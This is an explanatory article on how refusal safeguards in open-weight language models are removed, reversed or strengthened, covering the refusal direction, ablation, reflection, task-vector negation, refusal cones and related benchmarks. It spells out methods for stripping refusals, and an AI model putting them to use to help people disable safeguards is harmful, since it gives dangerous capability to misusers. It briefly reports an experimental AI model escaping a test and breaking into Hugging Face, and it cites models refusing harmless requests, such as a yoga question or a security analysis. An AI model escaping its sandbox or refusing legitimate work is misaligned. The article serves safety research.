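# Reversing or removing safety directions in open-weight AI models, and whether safeguards can resist it

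## Open weights, safety training and directions in a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers who publish language models this way usually train them first to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. These refusals depend on the model's parameters, which anyone with a copy can alter, either by training the model further or by editing it along geometric directions that researchers have linked to refusal. Researchers study how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, how much of the model's ability remains afterward, and whether developers can build a safeguard that resists removal.

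### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units arranged in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights to improve the network's output. An open-weight release is a set of files containing the weights, often many billions of them, and a description of how the layers fit together.

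People often call models with publicly released weights open source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the developers do not release the training pipeline or datasets. Withholding these makes a model hard to reproduce from scratch but does not make it harder to modify.

Open-weight models are widely used and not far behind the best closed ones. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag behind closed models at several months, while Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,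 cite estimates of six to twelve months. Hall also gives an example of how open-weight models can help users. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

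### Why the provider's safeguards stay behind

Users of a closed model send text to the provider's computers and get text back. The provider can filter out dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. It can also keep logs, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* attributes much of this to the provider's control over every point of access.

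All of these safeguards are software that runs on the provider's machines, separate from the model's weights. A person who downloads the model can run it on their own choice of computer, where no request passes through anyone else's filter or log. Some developers publish a filter along with the weights, but the user has to choose to switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some use for such filters against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components for companies that want to build a safe product.

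A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies already on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. The developer also loses the ability to see how people use the model.

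A model's size gives a little protection. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters will not run on a home computer, so Tse and colleagues attribute the risk from the largest models mainly to well-resourced actors. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes this as a logistical obstacle that disappears once someone with enough hardware hosts a copy with its safeguards removed for others to use.

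### Pretraining, safety training and fine-tuning

When a model runs without its provider's software, the only safeguards left are those that training built into the weights. Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not consistently answer questions or decline them.

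Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces replies and the training rewards the ones that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

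Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The same procedure can be used by a developer to add refusals, a hospital to adapt a model to radiology, or an attacker to train the refusals away. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected table is $W + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. For example, if $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that subjects 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, lists low-rank fine-tuning among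 the methods that have made tampering accessible.

### Willingness, knowledge and skill

A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. Willingness is whether the model complies with a request. Knowledge is whether its weights contain the relevant facts in a form it can produce. Skill is whether it can use facts in a task, such as writing a program that runs. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly separates possessing dangerous knowledge from handing it over. In that account, a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and its guardrails determine how much of that capability a malicious user gets.

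In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how often Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, complied with dangerous requests about biology. They separately measured the models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Removing the safeguards raised compliance sharply but left accuracy largely unchanged. They then multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". A model with 70 percent accuracy, for example, would score 0.035 if it complied with 5 percent of requests and 0.665 if it complied with 95 percent. Most of the original models scored below 0.05. With the safeguards removed, scores rose with model size, as one would expect if the larger models already had more of this knowledge.

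The result fits evidence, cited by Casper and colleagues, that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training comes later and mostly affects what a model does with that knowledge. Hossain and colleagues therefore distinguish refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones, which are meant to leave the model without the dangerous knowledge. An attacker who removes a refusal-based safeguard gets the knowledge at once, whereas an attacker facing an ignorance-based safeguard would also have to supply it.

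### Weights and activations as vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A list of $n$ numbers specifies a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The eight billion weights of a mid-sized model therefore specify a point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and every other setting of the same network's weights is another point. Fine-tuning moves the model from one point to another, so the change has a length and a direction.

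The weights stay the same while a model runs. The activations, the numbers the model computes along the way, differ with every piece of text. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter member of Meta's family, that vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it:

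$$h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$$

Here $h_l$ is one token's vector as it enters layer $l$, and $u_l$ is the update the layer computes, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. For a 100-token prompt, Llama-3-8B computes 100 vectors at each of its 32 layers, or about 13 million numbers in total. Anyone running the model on their own machine can inspect or change any of these numbers during the computation.

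### The linear hypothesis

People can't interpret those millions of numbers directly. One proposed way to make sense of them is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness: if an activation vector extends far along the furriness direction, the model is representing its input as something furry at that layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis more exactly. For a given property, there is a vector $\hat{d}$ of length one such that the projection $h^\top \hat{d}$, the extent of the activation $h$ along $\hat{d}$, rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property in the text.

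A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks fit the extra concepts in by letting their directions overlap. If so, changing an activation along one direction also shifts it slightly along the directions that overlap with it, and an edit aimed at a single behaviour may disturb others.

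The weaker evidence for the hypothesis comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes probes that could, from early in pretraining onward, distinguish concepts related to trustworthiness. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. For stronger evidence that a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activation along it and check whether the output changes.

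The idea that models represent concepts as directions remains a hypothesis, and possibly several. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of claims, which differ over which representations they treat as the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* tests the assumption that a concept has a single fixed direction, but only on the distinction between text that calls for reasoning and text that calls for recall. Establishing that refusal has a direction would take experiments on refusal itself, even if the hypothesis holds for other concepts such as furriness or truth.

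### What the attacker can do

Security researchers begin a test by stating a threat model, which describes the attacker's resources, permitted actions and goals. For open weights, Hossain and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the weights and activations, and so can read and change every number in the model. The attacker can also try as often as they like, because a failed attempt takes some computing time but alerts nobody and leaves the original files intact. The benchmark therefore runs each attack 40 times on each of its 21 models, with different settings, and keeps the most damaging result that meets its conditions, so a defence fails if even one of the 40 attempts succeeds.

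The attacker in this threat model also wants the model to remain capable. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, so a model that began at 45 percent may not fall below 40.5. When they dropped this condition and searched for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 59 percent on that test to 18. The judge rated its answers harmful, but a model with so little general ability would be a poor assistant, even for an attacker.

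A company that adapts an aligned model for a harmless purpose can unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, without noticing, and the benchmark includes this kind of accidental tampering. People can also use a tampered model without having the expertise to make one. Tse and colleagues observe that a single modified copy, once shared, can give many people access to a model with weakened safeguards.

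### How researchers score refusal, harmfulness and ability

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the model's reply as harmful. If the judge rates 150 of 200 replies as harmful, the rate is 75 percent. The judge is usually another language model, which can misclassify replies.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, since a model can also misunderstand a request or ramble. *Guardrails Under Test* reports on nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Of these, 57 percent were full refusals, and in another 15 percent the model warned of the danger and then supplied the content anyway. A judge that looks only for words of refusal would count these mixed replies as safe.

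StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. In the rubric version, a refusal scores 0, and any other reply gets the average of its marks for specificity and convincingness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers then average the scores over all requests, so a model can score 0.5 either by refusing half the requests and answering the rest in full, or by giving half-useful answers to all of them. Under a judge that counts any compliance as success, the attack success rate would be 50 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

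A low score doesn't prove that a model is cautious, either. Hossain and colleagues found that, before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-trained version scored 0.64. After reading the outputs, they attributed the difference mainly to the base model's poor grasp of instructions.

Scores from different harmfulness tests are also hard to compare. Across tampered models, increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other tests. The tests therefore measure something in common, but the correlations are too weak to treat their scores as interchangeable.

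Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, with up to ten options per question. Random guessing scores a little over 10 percent, so Qwen3-8B, at 18 percent, had lost most of its ability. Hossain and colleagues use a sample of 560 questions, on which a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The exam tests knowledge and reasoning more than skill in long tasks, but its scores track other abilities fairly well under tampering. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on separate tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by a tenth or more 79 to 89 percent of the time.

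## What it means to subtract, delete or reverse a direction

Someone editing a model can change its activations along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually average the model's activations over a set of harmful requests, do the same for a set of harmless ones, and take the difference. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models and could switch refusal off by deleting it. Deleting, subtracting and reversing a direction are different calculations, and they can produce quite different results from the same activation.

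### Three edits to one activation

Let $x$ be an activation and $r$ a direction of length one. In a two-dimensional example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, the projection of $x$ along $r$, written $r \cdot x$, is 3. The 4 stands for everything else the model has computed about the text, which in a real model would be thousands of numbers.

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount $c$:

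$$x' = x - c\,r$$

With $c = 2$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1, 4)$.

Directional ablation, or deletion, removes whatever component the activation has along $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

This gives $(0, 4)$. The size of the step now depends on the activation, since one that starts at $(7, 4)$ moves seven units to reach the same point.

Reflection removes the component twice, which changes its sign:

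$$x' = x - 2r\,(r \cdot x)$$

This gives $(-3, 4)$, as far from zero as before but on the other side.

A second subtraction moves the activation to $(-1, 4)$, a second ablation changes nothing, and a second reflection restores $(3, 4)$. Only ablation loses information, because it turns both $(3, 4)$ and $(7, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$, so the original activation can't be recovered from the result.

Reflection also keeps the activation's length at 5, while ablation shortens it to 4. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats edits of this kind as rotations within a plane. Rotating $(3, 4)$ by about 37 degrees gives $(0, 5)$, which has no component along $r$ but keeps its full length. Rotating $(3, 4)$ by about 74 degrees instead gives the reflection.

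Instead of intervening while the model runs, an editor can alter the weights so that no layer's update to the residual stream has a component along $r$. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) notes that both ablation and vector addition can be built into the weights in this way, without extra computation.

### Why zero may be the wrong target

Ablation sets the component along $r$ to zero. This is sensible if harmless requests produce activations with a component near zero, but that isn't guaranteed. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations often lie far from the origin, and that the usual level of a behaviour in a network is not zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and they object that earlier methods left out the constant.

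Suppose harmless requests average $(1, 4)$ in the toy case and harmful ones average $(3, 4)$. Ablation moves a typical harmful activation to $(0, 4)$, past the harmless average. It also moves a typical harmless activation to $(0, 4)$, which didn't need to move. The damage here would probably be slight. But if the first coordinates averaged 20 and 22 instead, ablation would move every activation about 20 units to erase a difference of 2.

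The correction is to delete the component and then put back the amount that harmless requests have on average. If $m$ is the mean harmless activation,

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + r\,(r \cdot m)$$

The typical harmful activation then goes to $(1, 4)$, and the typical harmless one stays where it was.

| Edit | Typical harmful activation, (3, 4) | Typical harmless activation, (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
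| Subtraction with c = 2 | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Reflection | (−3, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Ablation corrected to the harmless mean | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Subtraction works as well as the corrected edit on the harmful activation, because 2 happens to be the distance between the averages, but it works badly on the harmless one. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector in real models also pushed harmless activations outside their usual range.

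Marshall and colleagues also made their edit adjustable by adding back a chosen multiple of the difference between the two means. Whatever the prompt, a multiple of 0 should give the refusal level of a typical harmless request, and a multiple of 1 that of a typical harmful one. On ten models, this controlled refusal more consistently than adding a fixed vector, where the outcome still depends on the prompt's original activation. The control was imperfect, and multiples slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best.

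The most striking case was Hermes Eagle, a language model built on the recurrent RWKV architecture instead of the usual transformer. Plain ablation made it produce strings of digits and broken words, but with the corrected ablation it produced coherent text.

However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in small image-recognition networks, setting directions to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average over the training data. Ablation to zero also worked on the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The affine objection therefore explains some failures and gives a reason to check where harmless activations lie in a given model, but it does not show that ablation to zero generally fails.

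### Deletion compared with flipping

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared deleting and flipping directions in five open-weight chat models. They used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests, deletes the direction the classifier relied on, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. This finds several directions instead of one. An editor can then delete all of them from an activation or flip the activation's components along them.

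The flipping formula comes from research on grammar. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used it to make every classifier assign an activation to a chosen class. Unlike plain reflection, the formula changes the sign of a component only when the component is on the unwanted side. If the first coordinate should be negative, it changes $(3, 4)$ to $(-3, 4)$ but leaves $(-1, 4)$ unchanged. Plain reflection would move $(-1, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$, which is on the unwanted side. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) similarly uses a classifier to select the activations that need changing, then reflects and rotates them.

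Rocchetti and Ferrara found that flipping the classifiers' directions suppressed refusal about as well as ordinary ablation along the difference between the means. Deleting those directions was consistently less effective. Flipping only the few leading directions kept most of the effect and barely changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

The geometry may explain why deletion was weaker. Deleting the direction moved the activations for harmful requests to a point between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas flipping it moved them into the harmless cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. But the "opposite" in this experiment is a cluster of everyday requests, which an aligned model answers. Flipping caused the later layers to process harmful requests as harmless ones, and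 the model stopped refusing them, but it did not gain a new tendency opposed to refusal.

Whether flipping the sign overshoots therefore depends on where the harmless activations lie. If harmful requests average 3 along a direction and harmless ones average −3, flipping an average harmful activation moves it to the harmless average, while deletion moves it only halfway there. With the table's averages of 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, the same flip overshoots the harmless average by 4 units.

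### Subtracting a task vector

Edits to the weights also need a reference point, and here the base model provides one. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If $\theta$ stands for the full list of weights, the task vector for safety training and the rest of post-training together is

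$$\tau = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.4 in the aligned model, its entry in the task vector is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from the aligned weight returns it to 1.0, its value in the base model. Subtracting the full task vector does this for every weight, which undoes the training without reversing it. The result is the base model, which the developer may already have published.

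Subtracting the vector a second time gives 0.6, which lies as far below the base as the aligned model lies above it. This is reversal. For any multiple $k$,

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} - k\tau = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1 - k)\tau$$

When $k$ is between 0 and 1, the result lies between the aligned model and the base model. At $k = 0.5$, for instance, the weight is 1.2. The result goes past the base model only when $k$ is greater than 1, reaching weights that the original training never produced.

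In work on task vectors, this operation is called negation, a term that is easy to misread because the result depends on the starting model. Ilharco and colleagues apply the negated vector to the pretrained model, so even one full subtraction gives 0.6 in this example. This goes past the pretrained value of 1.0, which is why they describe negation as extrapolation. Applying the same negated vector to the aligned model gives 1.0. A report that someone "negated the safety vector" is therefore ambiguous unless it also names the starting model.

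### When "reversal" is the right word

These definitions describe only how an edit changes the numbers. How the edited model behaves is a separate question, and the word "reversal" can mislead readers about that behavior.

If an edited model answers harmful requests it used to refuse, but otherwise behaves as before and still does only what its users ask, "removal" describes the change better than "reversal". This is true even if the editor reflected the model's activations or moved its weights past those of the base model.

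An edited model might also give harmful answers to harmless requests, such as recommending a dangerous dose to a user who asks how to treat a headache. This is closer to the opposite of safe behaviour in general, but it isn't the opposite of refusal, since the user asked for nothing that a model ought to refuse. The edit must have changed something broader, such as the model's tendency to avoid hurting people. Tests that consist only of harmful requests would miss this change, because the attack success rate could be the same for this model as for one that only lost its refusals.

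Refusals of harmless requests are harder to classify, because they could result from either amplifying or reversing refusal. Adding the refusal direction to every activation may make the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, which is amplification. Reflecting every activation might in principle make the model refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. This would be a full reversal, because the model would still distinguish the two kinds of request but swap its responses to them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure refusal rates on both kinds of request.

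Deleting a direction can be used to repair a model as well as to attack it. Unedited models also refuse some harmless requests, often because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* reduces these false refusals by ablating a single vector.

### Opposite vectors and opposite behaviours

Any vector can be reversed, even if the behaviour it represents has no opposite. Sentiment does have one, since text can be positive or negative. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steered a small model from Google's open-weight Gemma family with a vector for positive sentiment. The vector's win ratio was 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones. Reversing its sign changed the ratios to 0.21 and 0.72.

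Refusal is less symmetrical. The usual vector runs from harmless requests to harmful ones, and a model answers the harmless ones normally. Moving past the harmless end may produce activations that don't match any kind of request, which training would not have taught the model to handle. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed a Gemma model hard against its refusal direction, its replies began with stray fragments of Russian-looking and French text. The paper suggests this happened because the direction partly overlaps with whatever keeps the model's reading of the prompt stable.

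The same paper gives an example in which the sign made almost no difference. The researchers looked for a direction that separated questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong, then pushed activations both ways along it. At the largest strength, a push either way corrected 17 percent of the wrong answers and left only 80 to 83 percent of the right ones intact. Most of the corrections came from a handful of questions that the model had already nearly answered correctly, and apparently any strong enough push could change those answers.

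Smaller pushes along the refusal direction have more predictable effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models, setting the size of each push relative to the average shift that harmful wording caused in that model's activations. Pushing against the direction at one and a half times that shift cancelled between 41 and 92 percent of the extra refusal that the inserted wording had produced. An equal push the other way made the models refuse more of the original, harmless texts. Half-sized pushes had smaller effects in the same directions, and random directions of equal length moved refusal by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this range, then, reversing the push reverses its effect on refusal, but pushing against the direction still only reduces refusal and does not produce an opposite behaviour.

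A vector can reliably separate two kinds of text and still have the wrong sign for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. In three models and across five concepts, they found heads where texts showing a concept lay clearly further along a vector, yet adding the vector made the model express the concept less and subtracting it made the model express the concept more. One of their examples was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction.

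Torop and colleagues traced the effect through later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an inverted vector shifted those heads' activations as though the concept were absent. By checking for this shift, they could identify inverted vectors without generating any text. Correcting the signs improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. So even when a vector detects a concept well, researchers still have to establish its sign by experiment, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

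### Adding the direction to strengthen refusal

The refusal direction can serve a defender too, with a positive sign. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their method rank-one safety injection. It changes every table of weights $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. "Rank-one" means that everything the edit adds to a layer's output lies along a single direction, $r$. The amount added is $\alpha$ times the average of the numbers in the original output. For example, if $r$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an output of $(3, 4)$, whose average is 3.5, becomes $(3.35, 4)$. The push varies with the input, and it would point away from refusal whenever the average was negative. The paper justifies the formula by its effect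 on an average input.

All nine aligned models tested refused more harmful requests, although several had little room to improve. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate rose from 81.3 to 99.5 percent. The method also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one set of them, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7 to 36.7 percent. Scores on MMLU, the exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed, changed by no more than 0.6 points. The largest side effect was in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6 to 91.4 percent.

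Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety constraints. These models refused so little that the usual comparison of harmful and harmless requests gave a poor direction. The researchers therefore instructed the models to refuse while they measured the direction, then dropped the instruction. Refusal rose by 22 to 36 percentage points. When they measured the direction without the instruction, the same formula with the same positive sign made three of the four models refuse less.

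The injection does not protect the model from someone who holds the weights and ablates the same direction. Everything the injection adds lies along $r$, and ablation removes everything along $r$. In the toy case, $(3.35, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, just as $(3, 4)$ did. The same happens in every table of weights that the method changed, so deleting $r$ from the strengthened model leaves exactly the same weights as deleting it from the original.

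## The refusal direction in a model's activations

Most research on deleting refusal builds on experiments that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they tested the refusal direction both by deleting it and by adding it. Later researchers have reproduced many of these results, but they disagree about whether refusal has one direction or several, and whether the largest and newest models can be made to stop refusing as easily.

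### Finding and testing the direction

The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests can be computed at every layer and at each of several token positions at the end of the prompt, which gives many candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a separate set of requests. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when deleted and caused refusal when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They describe the result as proof that such a direction exists, and say their method for finding it is probably not the best.

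The deletion test removed the direction at every layer and every token, so that no part of the model could use it, and gave each model 100 harmful requests. A search for typical refusal phrases identified refusals, and a classifier judged whether the replies were unsafe. The unedited models refused nearly all the requests. Deleting the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers.

In the addition test, researchers added the refusal vector at a single layer. They kept the vector at its full length, which is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The models then refused many of 100 harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that information about yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

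### Why the claim needs both tests

Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them. The difference between their average activations, like a probe, could therefore pick up information that doesn't affect refusal.

Deleting the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, but a model that stops refusing may just be too damaged to reply sensibly to anything. Adding the direction tests whether it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Damage is unlikely to explain a fluent refusal that cites an invented safety concern. If a direction passes both tests and the model otherwise works normally, the direction very probably influences refusal.

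Other directions might also pass these tests, and a push that a researcher adds may not resemble anything that happens in ordinary use. Arditi and colleagues have some evidence on ordinary use from Qwen 1.8B. They found an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets past a model's refusals when a user appends it to a request. The suffix made the refusal direction about as weak in the activations as it was for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it strong. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The direction and the refusals weakened together without anyone editing the activations, but the analysis covers only one model and one suffix.

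### The effect of the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also made the deletion permanent by writing it into the weights, which cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attack success rate depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

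| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Unlike the much shorter Qwen prompt, the default Llama-2 system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edited Llama models had lost their trained tendency to refuse but still followed instructions, including the one to avoid harmful content. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column better indicates what an attacker could achieve.

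The edit had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on a science exam, a mathematics test and MMLU changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

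### Several directions, or a cone of them

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked for refusal directions by adjusting a random vector step by step instead of averaging activations. They left the model unchanged. A vector scored well if deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it did not change the model's answers to harmless requests. On seven models, deleting the resulting direction suppressed refusal about as well as deleting the difference between the averages, and did about 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

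They then searched for whole regions of working directions. Suppose that in two dimensions both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ control refusal, and so does everything between them, such as $(0.6, 0.8)$. These directions form a cone. In general, a cone with $N$ dimensions contains every direction

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. The coefficients can't be negative, because a negative one would push away from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and deleting them one at a time. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

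A cone contains infinitely many working directions, but they could all act on one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because those layers were computing with altered activations. They therefore required that deleting one direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that met this stricter condition, and each suppressed refusal far better than a random direction, although the ones they found later were weaker.

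If these directions belong to separate mechanisms, deleting several at once should remove more refusal than deleting one. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the rate from deleting the standard mean-difference direction. Deleting several mean-difference directions taken from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but it comes from one small model. All the searches also used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by editing the model along the mean difference, and this may have limited how different the new directions could be.

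A single average treats all harmful requests as one cluster. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) looked instead for several closely related directions. They fitted a self-organising map to the activations for harmful requests. The map is a grid of points that spreads out to cover the data. They then subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from each point, which gave a set of directions. A map with only one point settles near the average of the harmful activations, so the usual refusal direction is a special case of this method.

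Piras and colleagues then searched for the combination of two to seven directions whose deletion gave the highest attack success rate on a validation set. They report that, across seven ordinary chat models and one with extra protection, this outperformed both deleting the single direction and prompt-based attacks. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over the single direction comes from deleting more directions, since some of it may come from the search itself.

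### Adding and deleting give different answers

Models refuse for many reasons other than safety. A request may be incomplete or call for something the model can't do, such as tasting food. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, which means they were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

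Despite these angles, adding the directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each group. When Joad and colleagues added any one of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B, it refused 92 to 100 percent of the first group and 93 to 100 percent of the second. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama-3-8B and almost none in Qwen-7B. Rates this close to 100 percent could hide differences between directions added at lower strengths, but when the researchers varied the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together for all the directions.

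The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, a direction derived from requests that treated the model as a person produced replies stressing that it was a machine, while one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

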